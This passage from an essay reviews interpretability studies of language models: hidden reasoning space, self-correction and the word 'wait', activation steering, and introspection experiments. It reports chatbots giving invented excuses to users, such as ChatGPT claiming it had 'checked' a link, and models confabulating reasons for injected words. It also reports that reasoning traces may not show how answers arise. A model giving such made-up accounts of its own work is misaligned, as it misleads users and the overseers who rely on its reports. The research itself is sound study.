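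The carrot couplet meets part of this test, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. Both words fit the rhyme, and "rabbit" fits the carrot and the hunger better. But the experiment doesn't show that Haiku compared the two on these grounds. A strong association between carrots and rabbits would have given the same result.

Another experiment in the J-lens study comes closer. The researchers showed Claude a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with a single character. Before the answer, the J-lens listed "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Swapping these patterns between the two versions reversed both answers.

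Nanda finds this result especially convincing, because he sees no reason for a model to represent "switch" at the full stop before its reply if it is only predicting the next token. The model had evidently made a decision that it did not write down, and that decision determined its answer. It is less clear whether the model deliberated, because the prompt supplied only one consideration and the lens strongly showed only the strategy that fitted it. A better test would give the model reasons on both sides, such as a good last outcome and a warning that the good outcomes were about to end, and vary the strength of each.

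### Removing the J-space

If a model's more complex reasoning depends on the J-space, the small part of the activations that the J-lens can read, then removing that part should harm that reasoning more than it harms routine writing. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten strongest J-lens patterns from the activations at each token, across a band of layers. They kept any pattern for a word that was among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, because removing it might only have stopped the model from saying an answer it had already reached.

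The researchers used light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers. The model still wrote fluently, and its predictions changed far less at most positions in ordinary documents than on the two-step questions. The heavy version reduced the model's accuracy on those questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. They then ran fourteen tasks, counting school mathematics problems with and without written working as two tasks.

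| Tasks | Result for Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable | At or near the normal score, even in the heavy version |
| Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets | Well below the score of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
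| School mathematics problems | Much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly |

The division between the tasks the model could still do without the J-space and those it couldn't doesn't match how people would sort tasks into automatic and deliberate. Few people would call a multiple-choice exam automatic and a summary deliberate. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that "automatic", for a language model, could mean "possible without the J-space". That would make it true by definition that only non-automatic tasks need the J-space. It is more informative that the model could still recognise a right answer among several choices but did poorly when it had to produce one that depended on an unstated inference.

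The separation is also imperfect. *J-Space* points out that removing more patterns, or removing them in later layers, can damage coherence too.

Some calculation doesn't need the J-space. Claude tracks the number of characters in a line, so when it continues a text with short lines, it breaks them in about the right place. While it did this, the J-lens listed no numbers, and an intervention that would have changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same intervention changed the answer from 46 to 65. A model can therefore calculate ahead mid-sentence, using a number it isn't ready to report, without anything that looks like deliberation.

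### The comparison with conscious thought

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop the global neuronal workspace theory, which inspired the J-lens study. According to this theory, most of the brain's processes are specialised and unconscious. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace, from which other processes can use it for speech, reasoning and control. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the J-space makes information available in much this way. They also see early signs of self-monitoring, their other requirement for a conscious machine.

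Dehaene and Naccache inspired one experiment that resembles a laboratory slip. Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, but did not name France. The researchers asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. After they removed the "France" pattern from the early layers of the J-space, Claude could still name France when asked, but when told to name a different country, it failed about five times as often as it did with the pattern intact. The early pattern apparently helps Claude hold back the obvious answer, a function that Dehaene and Naccache compare with the role of the prefrontal cortex. Holding back a tempting answer is useful in deliberation, but a model could do it without weighing anything.

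The paper also lists several differences between Claude and a person. Claude has no body that produces pleasure or pain, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights. The J-space seems to hold about six separate ideas at once, while human working memory holds three or four items. Keeping a concept in mind while doing arithmetic lowers Claude's performance only moderately, whereas people have great trouble doing two demanding tasks at once.

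The brain's workspace depends on loops, and for deliberation this is its most important difference from a transformer. Signals return to the areas they came from, so a person can keep an option in mind and reconsider it for as long as necessary. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token and cannot return to an earlier layer during that pass. Dehaene and Naccache think that successive layers may partly make up for this, and that the model also forms a kind of loop when it writes a token and then reads it.

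Dehaene and Naccache go further when they call the J-space a "covert deliberation space". They cite, among other reasons, cases in which the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fraud" while Claude read fabricated search results. Those words are signs of an unspoken assessment, but they don't show that Claude weighed one assessment against another. Anthropic invited the commentary, which grew out of several exchanges with one of its researchers, and the results support a theory that Dehaene and Naccache have defended for decades. This doesn't make their comparison wrong, but it is a reason to give weight to more hesitant reviewers.

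In a response that Anthropic published alongside the original paper, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that Claude has representations it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a single connected stream. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, each with its own mechanisms and little influence on the rest. If so, Claude might have no common place to compare different kinds of considerations, and its processing would be harder to describe as deliberation.

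### Written working

A model's reasoning trace often looks like deliberation. It may contain a proposed answer, an objection to it and another attempt. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody should call such text thinking. They accept that writing a trace improves the model's results, but they object to treating the raw trace as a way for users to watch the model reason.

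Part of their argument concerns training. In the method behind DeepSeek's R1 model, the model writes a trace and an answer, and a program checks the answer. Training then makes outputs that end in correct answers more likely, whether or not the steps in the trace were correct. A readable trace doesn't show much either, because developers can train for readability. DeepSeek used extra data and filtering to stop R1 from mixing English and Chinese in its traces.

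Kambhampati and colleagues also rely on experiments with problems for which a formal procedure can check every step. Some researchers, for instance, train models on the step-by-step records of search algorithms, which have exact rules. A checker can then test separately whether a model's answer is right and whether its trace, the steps it writes before the answer, leads there logically. Kambhampati and colleagues report that the studies they survey find faults in the traces' logic. They also cite a study by a major AI company in which models' answers did not always follow from their traces. If a model can give a correct answer after an invalid trace, a reader can't assume that the trace explains how the model reached the answer.

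The best-known case they criticise is the "aha moment", in which R1 wrote "aha" partway through a trace, as though it had suddenly realised something. They argue that a person's "aha" can signal a change of mental state, but that the model has no such state to change, and that its next run through the layers differs from the last one only because the text is one token longer.

This claim is too strong. The text determines a model's activations (apart from small numerical effects), but the activations at one token can represent something that earlier activations did not. In the couplet, "rabbit" became active at the line break and affected later words. A model could similarly represent a new result just before it wrote "aha", though Kambhampati and colleagues are right that the word alone doesn't show that it did.

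The best reply to them is that some tasks can't be done without the written steps. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of successive operations before producing a token. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without showing its working, 21 peaked in the J-lens readout about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, near the end. At that pace, the model would have room for perhaps one more step. Another model might start earlier or work faster, but any model will run out of layers if the chain is long enough. Writing "21" lets a model begin the next step with that result already in the text.

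Nanda makes a similar argument, adding that the need for more steps gives models a reason to write down intermediate results, especially on the hardest tasks. The mathematics results fit this explanation, because removing the J-space hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when it wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps substituted for the missing internal representations. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the steps contained. A useful control would be to test whether writing the same amount of irrelevant text also helped.

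Kambhampati and colleagues can accept most of this reply. They speculate that intermediate tokens act as a scaffold, and such tokens could be necessary even if they don't mean what they seem to. The remaining dispute is whether the model uses the readable content to reach its answer. Researchers can test this for a particular trace by changing "21" to "31" and letting the model continue. If the answer changes from 49 to 69, the model was calculating with the number it had written.

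The same approach can test for deliberation without access to activations. Suppose a trace compares two flights, one cheaper and one faster, and then recommends the cheaper one. A researcher could edit only the price in the trace and see whether the recommendation changes. If the model's choices consistently follow such edits to the reasons on both sides, its written comparison is affecting its choice, as the definition of deliberation requires. If the recommendation stays the same whatever the trace says, the comparison did not affect it.

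### What may be said of "36 + 59 is 85, wait, 95"

A reader can tell from the text alone that the reply gave a wrong sum and then the right one. The reader can also say that the model did some computation before each number, and that it produced "95" from text that included "85". The text doesn't establish that the model was still working out the sum when it wrote "85", or that it added the numbers again afterwards.

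The wrong answer of 85 could also come from a process quite unlike the forgotten carry that a reader would imagine. A person who adds the tens digits 3 and 5 but forgets to carry the 1 will get 85, but the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has no carrying step. In the simplified version of its method, an estimate of 89 instead of 92 would be enough to produce 85, because 85 is the nearest number to 89 that ends in 5.

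A researcher investigating the slip would first examine the scores and activations just before "85". If "95" had the highest score, the model had already worked out the right answer and the sampler drew a different one, so the model was no longer calculating. If "85" had the highest score and the model represented both the correct last digit and an estimate below 90, the model had done the calculation and got it wrong. To test whether the model added again before "95", the researcher could rerun the reply up to "wait" and, at that point, replace the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 with the one for adding two 9s. If the second number then ended in 8, the model was using the feature to produce its correction, as Haiku did with the date of the journal.

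To show that the model deliberated, researchers would also need evidence that it represented both 85 and 95 as possible answers, along with something that counted against one of them, such as an estimate of the sum's size. They would then need to show that changing that estimate changes which number the model writes. Even a person who says "85, wait, 95" has usually just added the numbers again rather than deliberated.

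## When a model interrupts and corrects itself

A model that writes "36 + 59 is 85, wait, 95" may have detected its error internally, as most readers will assume. In that case, something in the activations registered the error, perhaps because they already favoured 95 when the sampler drew "85". Another possibility is rereading, in which the model processed its earlier words and found them wrong, as it would with the same sum in a pupil's homework. Or the "wait" may be a habit learned from training text, where the word often interrupts working whether or not anything is wrong.

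These explanations overlap, because a model also uses activations to reread its text, but they make different predictions. If an internal signal causes corrections, disabling it should make them rarer even when the wrong words stay in the text. The signal should also indicate which errors the model will catch. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) proposes looking for this signal at the line break after an answer, where earlier work had found activations that drive the confidence a model reports. If the model keeps a separate evaluation of its answer there, those activations should be better than its stated confidence at predicting which errors it detects.

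If rereading its own text is enough for a model to catch an error, it should also correct the same wrong words in a fresh run, whatever produced them. If "wait" is only a habit, it should appear about as often after sound steps as after faulty ones, and training on examples of self-correction should make a model say "wait" more often without improving its corrections.

### Steering a model off the subject

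A model normally computes all its activations from the text, so it is hard to tell whether it detected an error internally or noticed it by rereading. To get around this, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used steering, which adds a pattern to the activations that does not come from the text. They asked Llama-3.3-70B everyday questions and, while it answered, added a pattern for an unrelated topic at every token.

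In one example, the question was how to calculate probability and the added pattern concerned body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started a more relevant explanation. This second attempt still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, a law of optics.

The researchers used 38 questions and set the steering strength separately for each topic, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 points out of 100. Weaker steering had little effect, and much stronger steering produced gibberish. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the replies. It counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly marked one, so the results leave out any recovery that wasn't marked.

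| Condition | Replies that restarted | Replies that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering (7,892 trials, several models) | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with 26 selected features disabled | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with 26 random features disabled | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

All rows except the first are for Llama-3.3-70B. Four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of steered replies, and the researchers can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference.

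Llama did not restart without steering, which counts against the simplest version of the habit explanation, in which it says "wait" regardless of how its answer is going. But more than nine in ten steered replies contained no restart, even though most first attempts scored badly. About half of the restarts led to a higher score, but this is less impressive than it may seem, because a reply that restarts has usually gone so wrong that even an unguided second attempt would often do better.

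To test whether the steering itself had triggered the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies that had gone off topic and had the model continue from them, as the start of a new reply, without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the passage, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering, on the same questions, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of replies, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

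The two restart rates are not perfectly comparable, because the test needed long off-topic passages and so excluded questions where the steered model had corrected itself early. The main conclusion doesn't depend on that comparison. The fresh run had no steering in its activations, so the off-topic words alone were enough to produce a restart. This is good evidence for rereading, although the steered runs may also have had an internal cause.

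The 26 disabled features provide some evidence of such a cause. The researchers found them by comparing the model's activations on replies paired with the right questions and on the same replies shuffled among the questions. Disabling the features that differed most clearly between the two sets reduced restarts by a quarter, while disabling random features of similar strength did not reduce them.

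It is less clear what these features represent. About half were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text. Their automatically generated labels include hesitation, expressions of dismay and formatting. Disabling a feature that helps the model write hesitant phrases could reduce restarts without affecting its ability to detect anything. The researchers repeated the test on 20 new questions and again report a reduction. But with about 240 replies in each condition, their percentages work out to 12 improved restarts with the features active and nine with all of them disabled, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

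### Staying on the subject

Off-topic text can produce a restart by itself, so McKenzie and colleagues treat the recovery afterwards as the result that most needs explaining. The steering kept pushing the model towards the irrelevant topic at every later token, yet the model sometimes stayed with the question.

After a model corrects itself, the new text might be keeping it on topic, since a model that has just written several sentences about probability is likely to write another. The researchers tested this on 447 recoveries. The steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance when it started from nothing and 30.4 when it continued a relevant passage as long as the recovered text. The text it wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. Relevant context therefore accounts for 21.8 of the 45.8 points gained, a little under half.

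The researchers suggest three possible sources for the rest. The model's particular wording may be more helpful than a generic passage, the act of correcting may engage other internal processes, or the model may use the steering as information about what to suppress. They can't yet distinguish between these possibilities.

Selection may also explain some of it. By the paper's definition, a recovery counts only if the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the 447 cases were selected partly for the quality of the text after the correction. The continuations from the supplied passages were not selected this way. A fairer test would restart generation from each corrective sentence several times and average all the continuations, including the failures.

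The team also tried to teach a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to correct itself. They used replies that drift off topic, then include an admission of the drift and a proper answer, but trained the model only on the text from the admission onwards. With more of these examples in the training data, the steered model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. The habit explanation predicts this result. However, continued steering may have limited how good any correction could be, and the researchers tried only one training method.

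The instruction to get back on track had a similar effect on the larger model. It made restarts about four times as common, but roughly half of them succeeded with or without the instruction.

### A million reasoning traces

Readers see "wait" more often in the reasoning traces of models such as DeepSeek's R1 than in experiments that steer a chatbot towards body positions while it answers. R1's "aha moment" made such interruptions famous. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces to see whether a change of strategy partway through is associated with a better answer.

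Researchers trained small models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and collected reasoning traces at successive stages of training and at four sampling temperatures. GPT-4o judged whether the model had abandoned one approach for another in each trace, so a trace did not count just because it contained the word "wait". About 6.3% of the traces contained such a change.

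Accuracy was usually lower in traces where the model changed strategy. For the smallest model, traces with a change were right 2.57% of the time and those without one 16.44%. That comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, because about five in six of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and the gap shrank to about eight points between traces for the same problem. In crosswords, traces with a change were right more often, at 20.1% against 9.6%, but this difference was not significant after controlling for the clue.

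Changing strategy may not have caused the lower accuracy in mathematics, since an attempt that is going badly offers more reasons to change course. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro call these changes symptoms of unstable inference.

They then prompted the smallest model to reconsider by running it again with the added words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy across all answers rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was larger among the fifth of answers where the model had been most uncertain, meaning that its probabilities were spread over many tokens. The prompt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones but also 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. It made almost no difference on crosswords or Rush Hour.

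The models that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (weights), and most of the traces came from the smallest. Larger models may use interruptions better. The researchers also checked GPT-4o and R1, and accuracy again tended to be lower after a change of strategy. But they give R1's rate of strategy changes as at most 0.25% in one analysis and 4.96% in another, so the study is not a reliable source for how often R1 changes strategy.

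### When doubt is justified

A model's second attempt may succeed only because it tried again. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They took runs in which two Qwen3 models had reached a wrong answer, cut each run off at various points, and let the model continue either directly or after a short expression of doubt. A cue such as "Wait, is that correct?" led to the right answer in around 15% of the failed runs. The advantage over continuing directly was clearest when they kept 90% of the run, because continuing without a cue then almost never succeeded.

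The cue did not indicate where the error was. The word "wait" can therefore affect the answer even when the model did not generate it, and a habitual "wait" could help somewhat. But every run in this test was already wrong, so doubt was always justified.

Unprompted doubts are much less accurate. Kim and colleagues studied doubts that four reasoning models raised when no error was visible in the text. On average, only 24.4% of these doubts fell on reasoning that was wrong. The rest fell on correct reasoning, so the doubts look more like a habit than reliable error detection.

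Such doubts still accounted for 22% to 35% of the successful corrections in those models. The other corrections followed a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, as we would expect if the model were rereading its own text. Kim and colleagues argue that even inaccurate doubts are useful, because some wrong solutions contain no visible contradiction. This is reasonable, as long as the model doesn't abandon too many right answers.

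The claim that uncertainty cannot influence later text until the model writes it down is less convincing. In the rhyming experiments, Claude wrote towards a word it had represented internally but not yet written.

### The activations before "wait"

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations just before "wait" affect more than that one word. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. From 32,768 features, they picked the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. They then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100.

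Strengthening features that make "wait" more likely often caused the model to repeat the word over and over. Strengthening features that make it less likely had more varied effects. Some of these features sent the model back to the start of the problem, some made it express uncertainty, and others led it to finish or prolong its reasoning.

This supports a weaker form of the internal explanation, in which the activations before "wait" help determine how the reasoning continues but need not represent an error. The detailed comparison used only one problem. Changing the course of a trace also did not reliably improve it. When the researchers strengthened four of the features on 100 mathematics problems, all four made the traces longer, but accuracy stayed near its usual 81% for three of them and fell to 61% for the fourth.

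Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, studied when the word "wait" accompanies progress towards an answer. They cut off reasoning traces at successive points, had the model answer from what it had written so far, and recorded the probability of the right answer. In successful traces, this probability often jumped. Before the jump, "wait" tended to introduce another approach, while afterwards it usually introduced a check of an answer the model had already reached.

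A 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 1,000 examples used roughly 1.5 times as many "waits" before the jump as a model of the same size trained on about 800,000. In the model trained on more examples, a "wait" was about four times as likely to precede a very large rise in the probability of the right answer. These results are correlational, and that model may simply be better at mathematics. But they fit the steering experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, in which a little training taught the model the phrase without making its corrections more successful.

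If "wait" is only a habit, banning it should do little harm. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped reasoning models from producing it and similar words, including "hmm" and "but". On mathematics problems, the traces became 13% to 31% shorter and accuracy stayed roughly the same. Accuracy dropped more on some visual tasks, with one model falling from 34.75% to 27.50% on a difficult set of picture problems.

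When Hwang and colleagues suppressed a shorter list of words associated with wrong answers, two heavily trained models scored about four points lower. The two studies used different benchmarks, so their results need not conflict. Banning certain words also doesn't stop a model from revising its work. Wang and colleagues describe a trace in which the model still caught and discarded a false solution.

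The most recent models also often fail to act on a problem they have pointed out. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode words in pictures and the arrangement of characters. The researchers tracked which answer the model favoured in each trace, the evidence for it and how well the two fitted together. Depending on the model, 32.7% to 66.9% of traces in which it explicitly identified a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also dropped between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better interpretations they found.

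Revision still helped overall. In the traces where the researchers could compare a first answer with a final one, the final answers were more accurate for all 11 models, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol improved the most, but its recorded traces averaged only 105 characters per puzzle, so they almost certainly omit some of its working.

Earlier text can also make an error harder to abandon. In a follow-up with two Qwen models, Guo and colleagues removed the earlier reasoning but kept the puzzle and a note of the evidence and the conflict. One model then kept its wrong answer in 25.0% of cases, down from 56.7%, and the other in 9.1%, down from 47.7%. Correct answers rose much less, from 10.0% to 18.3% and from 11.4% to 15.9%, because the models often replaced one wrong answer with another.

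### Its own errors and a user's

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models are much less likely to correct an error in their own text than the same error in a user's message, so rereading is not the whole explanation. The paper calls this difference the self-correction blind spot. It averaged 64.5%, which means, roughly, that models missed about two-thirds of the errors in their own output that they could have corrected if the errors had come from someone else.

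*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced the average self-correction blind spot across 14 open models by 89.3%, which would leave a blind spot of about 7%. The models therefore had most of the knowledge they needed to correct errors but did not normally apply it to their own text.

A network processes its own words the same way it processes a user's, so the difference in how it handles errors must come from the surrounding text, such as the markers that show who is speaking. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes models' blind spot for their own errors to training. Models that saw few examples of correction rarely produced words such as "wait" after their own errors, although they did when judging errors from outside. Several reasoning models most often began with such a word after making an error.

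Habit and rereading seem to work together when a model corrects itself. Once it writes "wait", as it learned to do in training, a correction is likely to follow, and the model can use what it knows about the earlier error. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* proposes that producing a token suppresses the model's ability to detect an error in it. But one added word can prompt a correction, so a simpler possibility is that a model usually builds on an assistant's earlier statements because its training text seldom showed assistants retracting what they had just written.

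An ordinary user can try a version of this comparison by pasting a chatbot's wrong answer into a new conversation, presenting it as someone else's work, and asking for a check. If the chatbot finds the error, it had the knowledge to correct it, but this test doesn't show whether any internal signal was present in the original conversation.

### Checking what changed

The word "wait" is a poor guide to whether a model has corrected anything. Guo and colleagues tested this on 110 traces in which people had confirmed 62 effective revisions. Searching for reflective phrases scored 65.3% on a measure that penalises both missed revisions and false alarms, while tracking the answer, the evidence and the fit between them scored 80.3%.

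A simpler check is to ignore the word "wait" and compare the model's claims before and after it. In a correction, the claim changes and the new one is better by some standard outside the reply, such as a calculator. "85, wait, 95" passes. "The answer is 95. Wait, let me double-check. Yes, 95" doesn't, because the answer stays the same. A chatbot that is asked for a seahorse emoji and replaces a dragon with a shrimp also fails, because the new answer is no better. Comparing the correction with the final answer also shows whether the model went back to its original error.

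## Asking the model whether it meant what it said

When a chatbot doesn't correct itself, users often ask it what went wrong. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) examines 24 such conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real chats. In each, the user noticed an error and pursued it over several turns.

Some users stated a fact that contradicted the chatbot's claim. Others tested it with questions whose answers they already knew, or complained to it directly. Still others suggested a cause, asking whether the chatbot had hallucinated or deceived them. These last questions are the least likely to produce useful information, because the chatbot can answer them simply by agreeing.

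The title of the thesis comes from ChatGPT's exchange with a user who wanted the support page for an Acer laptop. When the user complained about getting several wrong links, ChatGPT replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked", though it had never checked. The model probably produced this excuse because a help-desk worker could truthfully give it.

Erdal uses the term "performative accountability" for the way the chatbot's replies mirror how the user treats the error. A user who demands an excuse tends to get one. The thesis can't show how common invented excuses are, because Erdal looked for long disputes and found some by searching for repeated apologies.

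A model can produce a convincing explanation for its error without access to the cause. It can use the transcript, which the user can also read, and what it learned from its training text about how people explain mistakes. It may have no information about the software around it, such as the temperature the operator chose or whether a filter changed the reply.

Erdal also says that a model has no memory of why it generated an earlier response, which goes a little too far. While a model writes its answer, it can draw on its activations at earlier positions in the conversation, including those just before the disputed word. The software either stores these activations or recomputes them from the same text. Some information about the earlier state is therefore available, unless the product has since switched to another model. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses that information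 when someone asks.

### Four criteria for introspection

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspection. For example, a chatbot that has written "36 + 59 is 85" might describe its own state by replying "sorry, I slipped" when the user objects.

The first criterion is accuracy. Under the likeliest-token standard, the reply is accurate only if "95" scored higher than "85". Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when adding two numbers was inaccurate, since researchers found no such step.

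The second requirement is grounding, which means the description must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A chatbot that writes "sorry, I slipped" after every complaint fails this test, even when it happens to be right. Lindsey's example is a model that, without inspecting anything, correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to.

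The third criterion, internality, requires the state to influence the description through a route inside the model, not through text the model has written. Checking the addition shows that 85 is wrong, so the model could infer the slip from the transcript. Most user complaints have this problem because they concern errors users can see.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent the fact that it is in the state. Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model to say "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about" because of the question, then write "love" only because of the stimulation. A trained tendency to apologise could similarly produce "sorry, I slipped" even if the model had not registered any mismatch between "85" and its earlier computation. Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect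 evidence on this criterion.

### The "bread" experiment

One of those experiments closely resembles asking a chatbot whether it meant what it said. Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

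The model might have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely response, as an outsider could. Or it might have compared "bread" with what its activations had represented just before the word appeared.

To distinguish between these possibilities, Lindsey changed the model's activations but kept the text the same. He got a pattern for "bread" by recording the activations as the model prepared to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average of its activations for 100 other words. He then added this pattern while the model processed the original sentence, before the inserted word. Lindsey calls this use of steering "concept injection."

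With the pattern added, the model more often said that it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one of the two examples Lindsey presents, the model acknowledged that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. In the other, the explanation was plausible and the model stated it confidently.

He repeated the test, with several controls, on 50 random pairs of a sentence and an inserted word. He measured how often the model called the word accidental, using another Claude model to judge the replies.

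| What Lindsey did | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Added no pattern | How often the model normally disowns the word |
| Added the pattern for a different random word | Whether any disturbance makes the model accept the word |
| Added the matching pattern after the word, during the question | Whether the pattern must be present before the word |
| Asked the model to copy the sentence | Whether the pattern had overwritten its reading of the text |

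Claude Opus 4.1 disavowed the word less often when Lindsey added the matching pattern in a range of layers around the middle of the model. The effect was strongest slightly past the halfway point. Adding the same pattern after the word had no similar effect.

Lindsey compared models by the largest reduction in disavowal rate he found for each across the layers and strengths he tried. He measured each reduction from the rate with no pattern or the rate with a random pattern, whichever was lower. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones.

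The smaller effects are weak evidence, because picking the best of many settings inflates the result. Suppose a model disowned the word 90% of the time whatever pattern Lindsey added. With 50 trials per setting, the lowest rate among 20 settings would typically be about eight points below 90% by chance. The evidence for Opus 4.1 is better, because its effect appeared across neighbouring layers and depended on when Lindsey added the pattern.

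The visible conversation was identical with and without the pattern, so a change in the answer must have come from the activations. To that extent, the model had access to an earlier state, and one could say it was right about having represented bread. But it was wrong to take responsibility for the word "bread", which Lindsey had put in the reply, and its reason for choosing the word was made up.

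It is less clear that the model was consulting an intention. The added pattern may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so "bread" looked like a sensible response when the model considered the question. The copying test shows the model could still read the words, but it doesn't rule out a change in what the model associated with them. Lindsey acknowledges that the model could be using anything between the raw text and a late representation of its planned output.

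An ordinary slip would probably be harder to detect than "bread". If the sampler draws "85" at a probability of 11%, the model's earlier activations probably favoured "85" somewhat, so the mismatch is smaller than for a random word chosen by a researcher, which may have had almost no support.

### Recognising its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found other evidence that models treat their own words differently, without asking them anything. They measured the entropy of each prediction, which is a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

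$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If one token has a 99% probability and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. If each has 50%, it is about 0.69.

Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the replies. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies, so the effect can't simply be due to one model writing predictable text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The version of Llama without post-training showed no comparable drop in entropy on the chat model's text.

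The chat models also tended to settle on a topic before writing the first token of a reply to an open-ended prompt. When the researchers inserted an opening on a different topic, the models' later predictions became less certain. This fits the idea that an earlier plan remains available to compare with the text.

The models could also report when someone else had written part of their reply. But Asvin G. and Lindsey found that this ability used a different mechanism from the drop in entropy, and that it became active only just before the model had to give its assessment. A model's answer to "did you mean that?" therefore doesn't come from a monitor that was running all along. The model may continue its own text with unusual certainty and still give the wrong answer when asked who wrote it.

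### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey also tested whether models could notice concept injection. He told them he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The commercially released models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection, though that result is still compatible with an underlying false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The roughly 80% of trials that failed even at the best settings are a larger problem for anyone relying on such reports.

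Lindsey considered whether injections make a model more likely to say yes to any question. He repeated them with unrelated questions to which the answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. He also changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials, so it was probably not claiming detection just so it could mention the concept.

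The results were much weaker when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of those without. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Similarly, when a user asks a chatbot about an odd word, the chatbot has no description of what might have gone wrong inside it.

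### Knowing that something is wrong, but not what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Among coherent replies, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 31.7% and named the right concept in at most 12.9%. Neither model produced a false detection in its trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

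When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" in 74.8% of cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses were usually just common, concrete and pleasant words, but they should have been related to the injected concept if the models had partial access to it.

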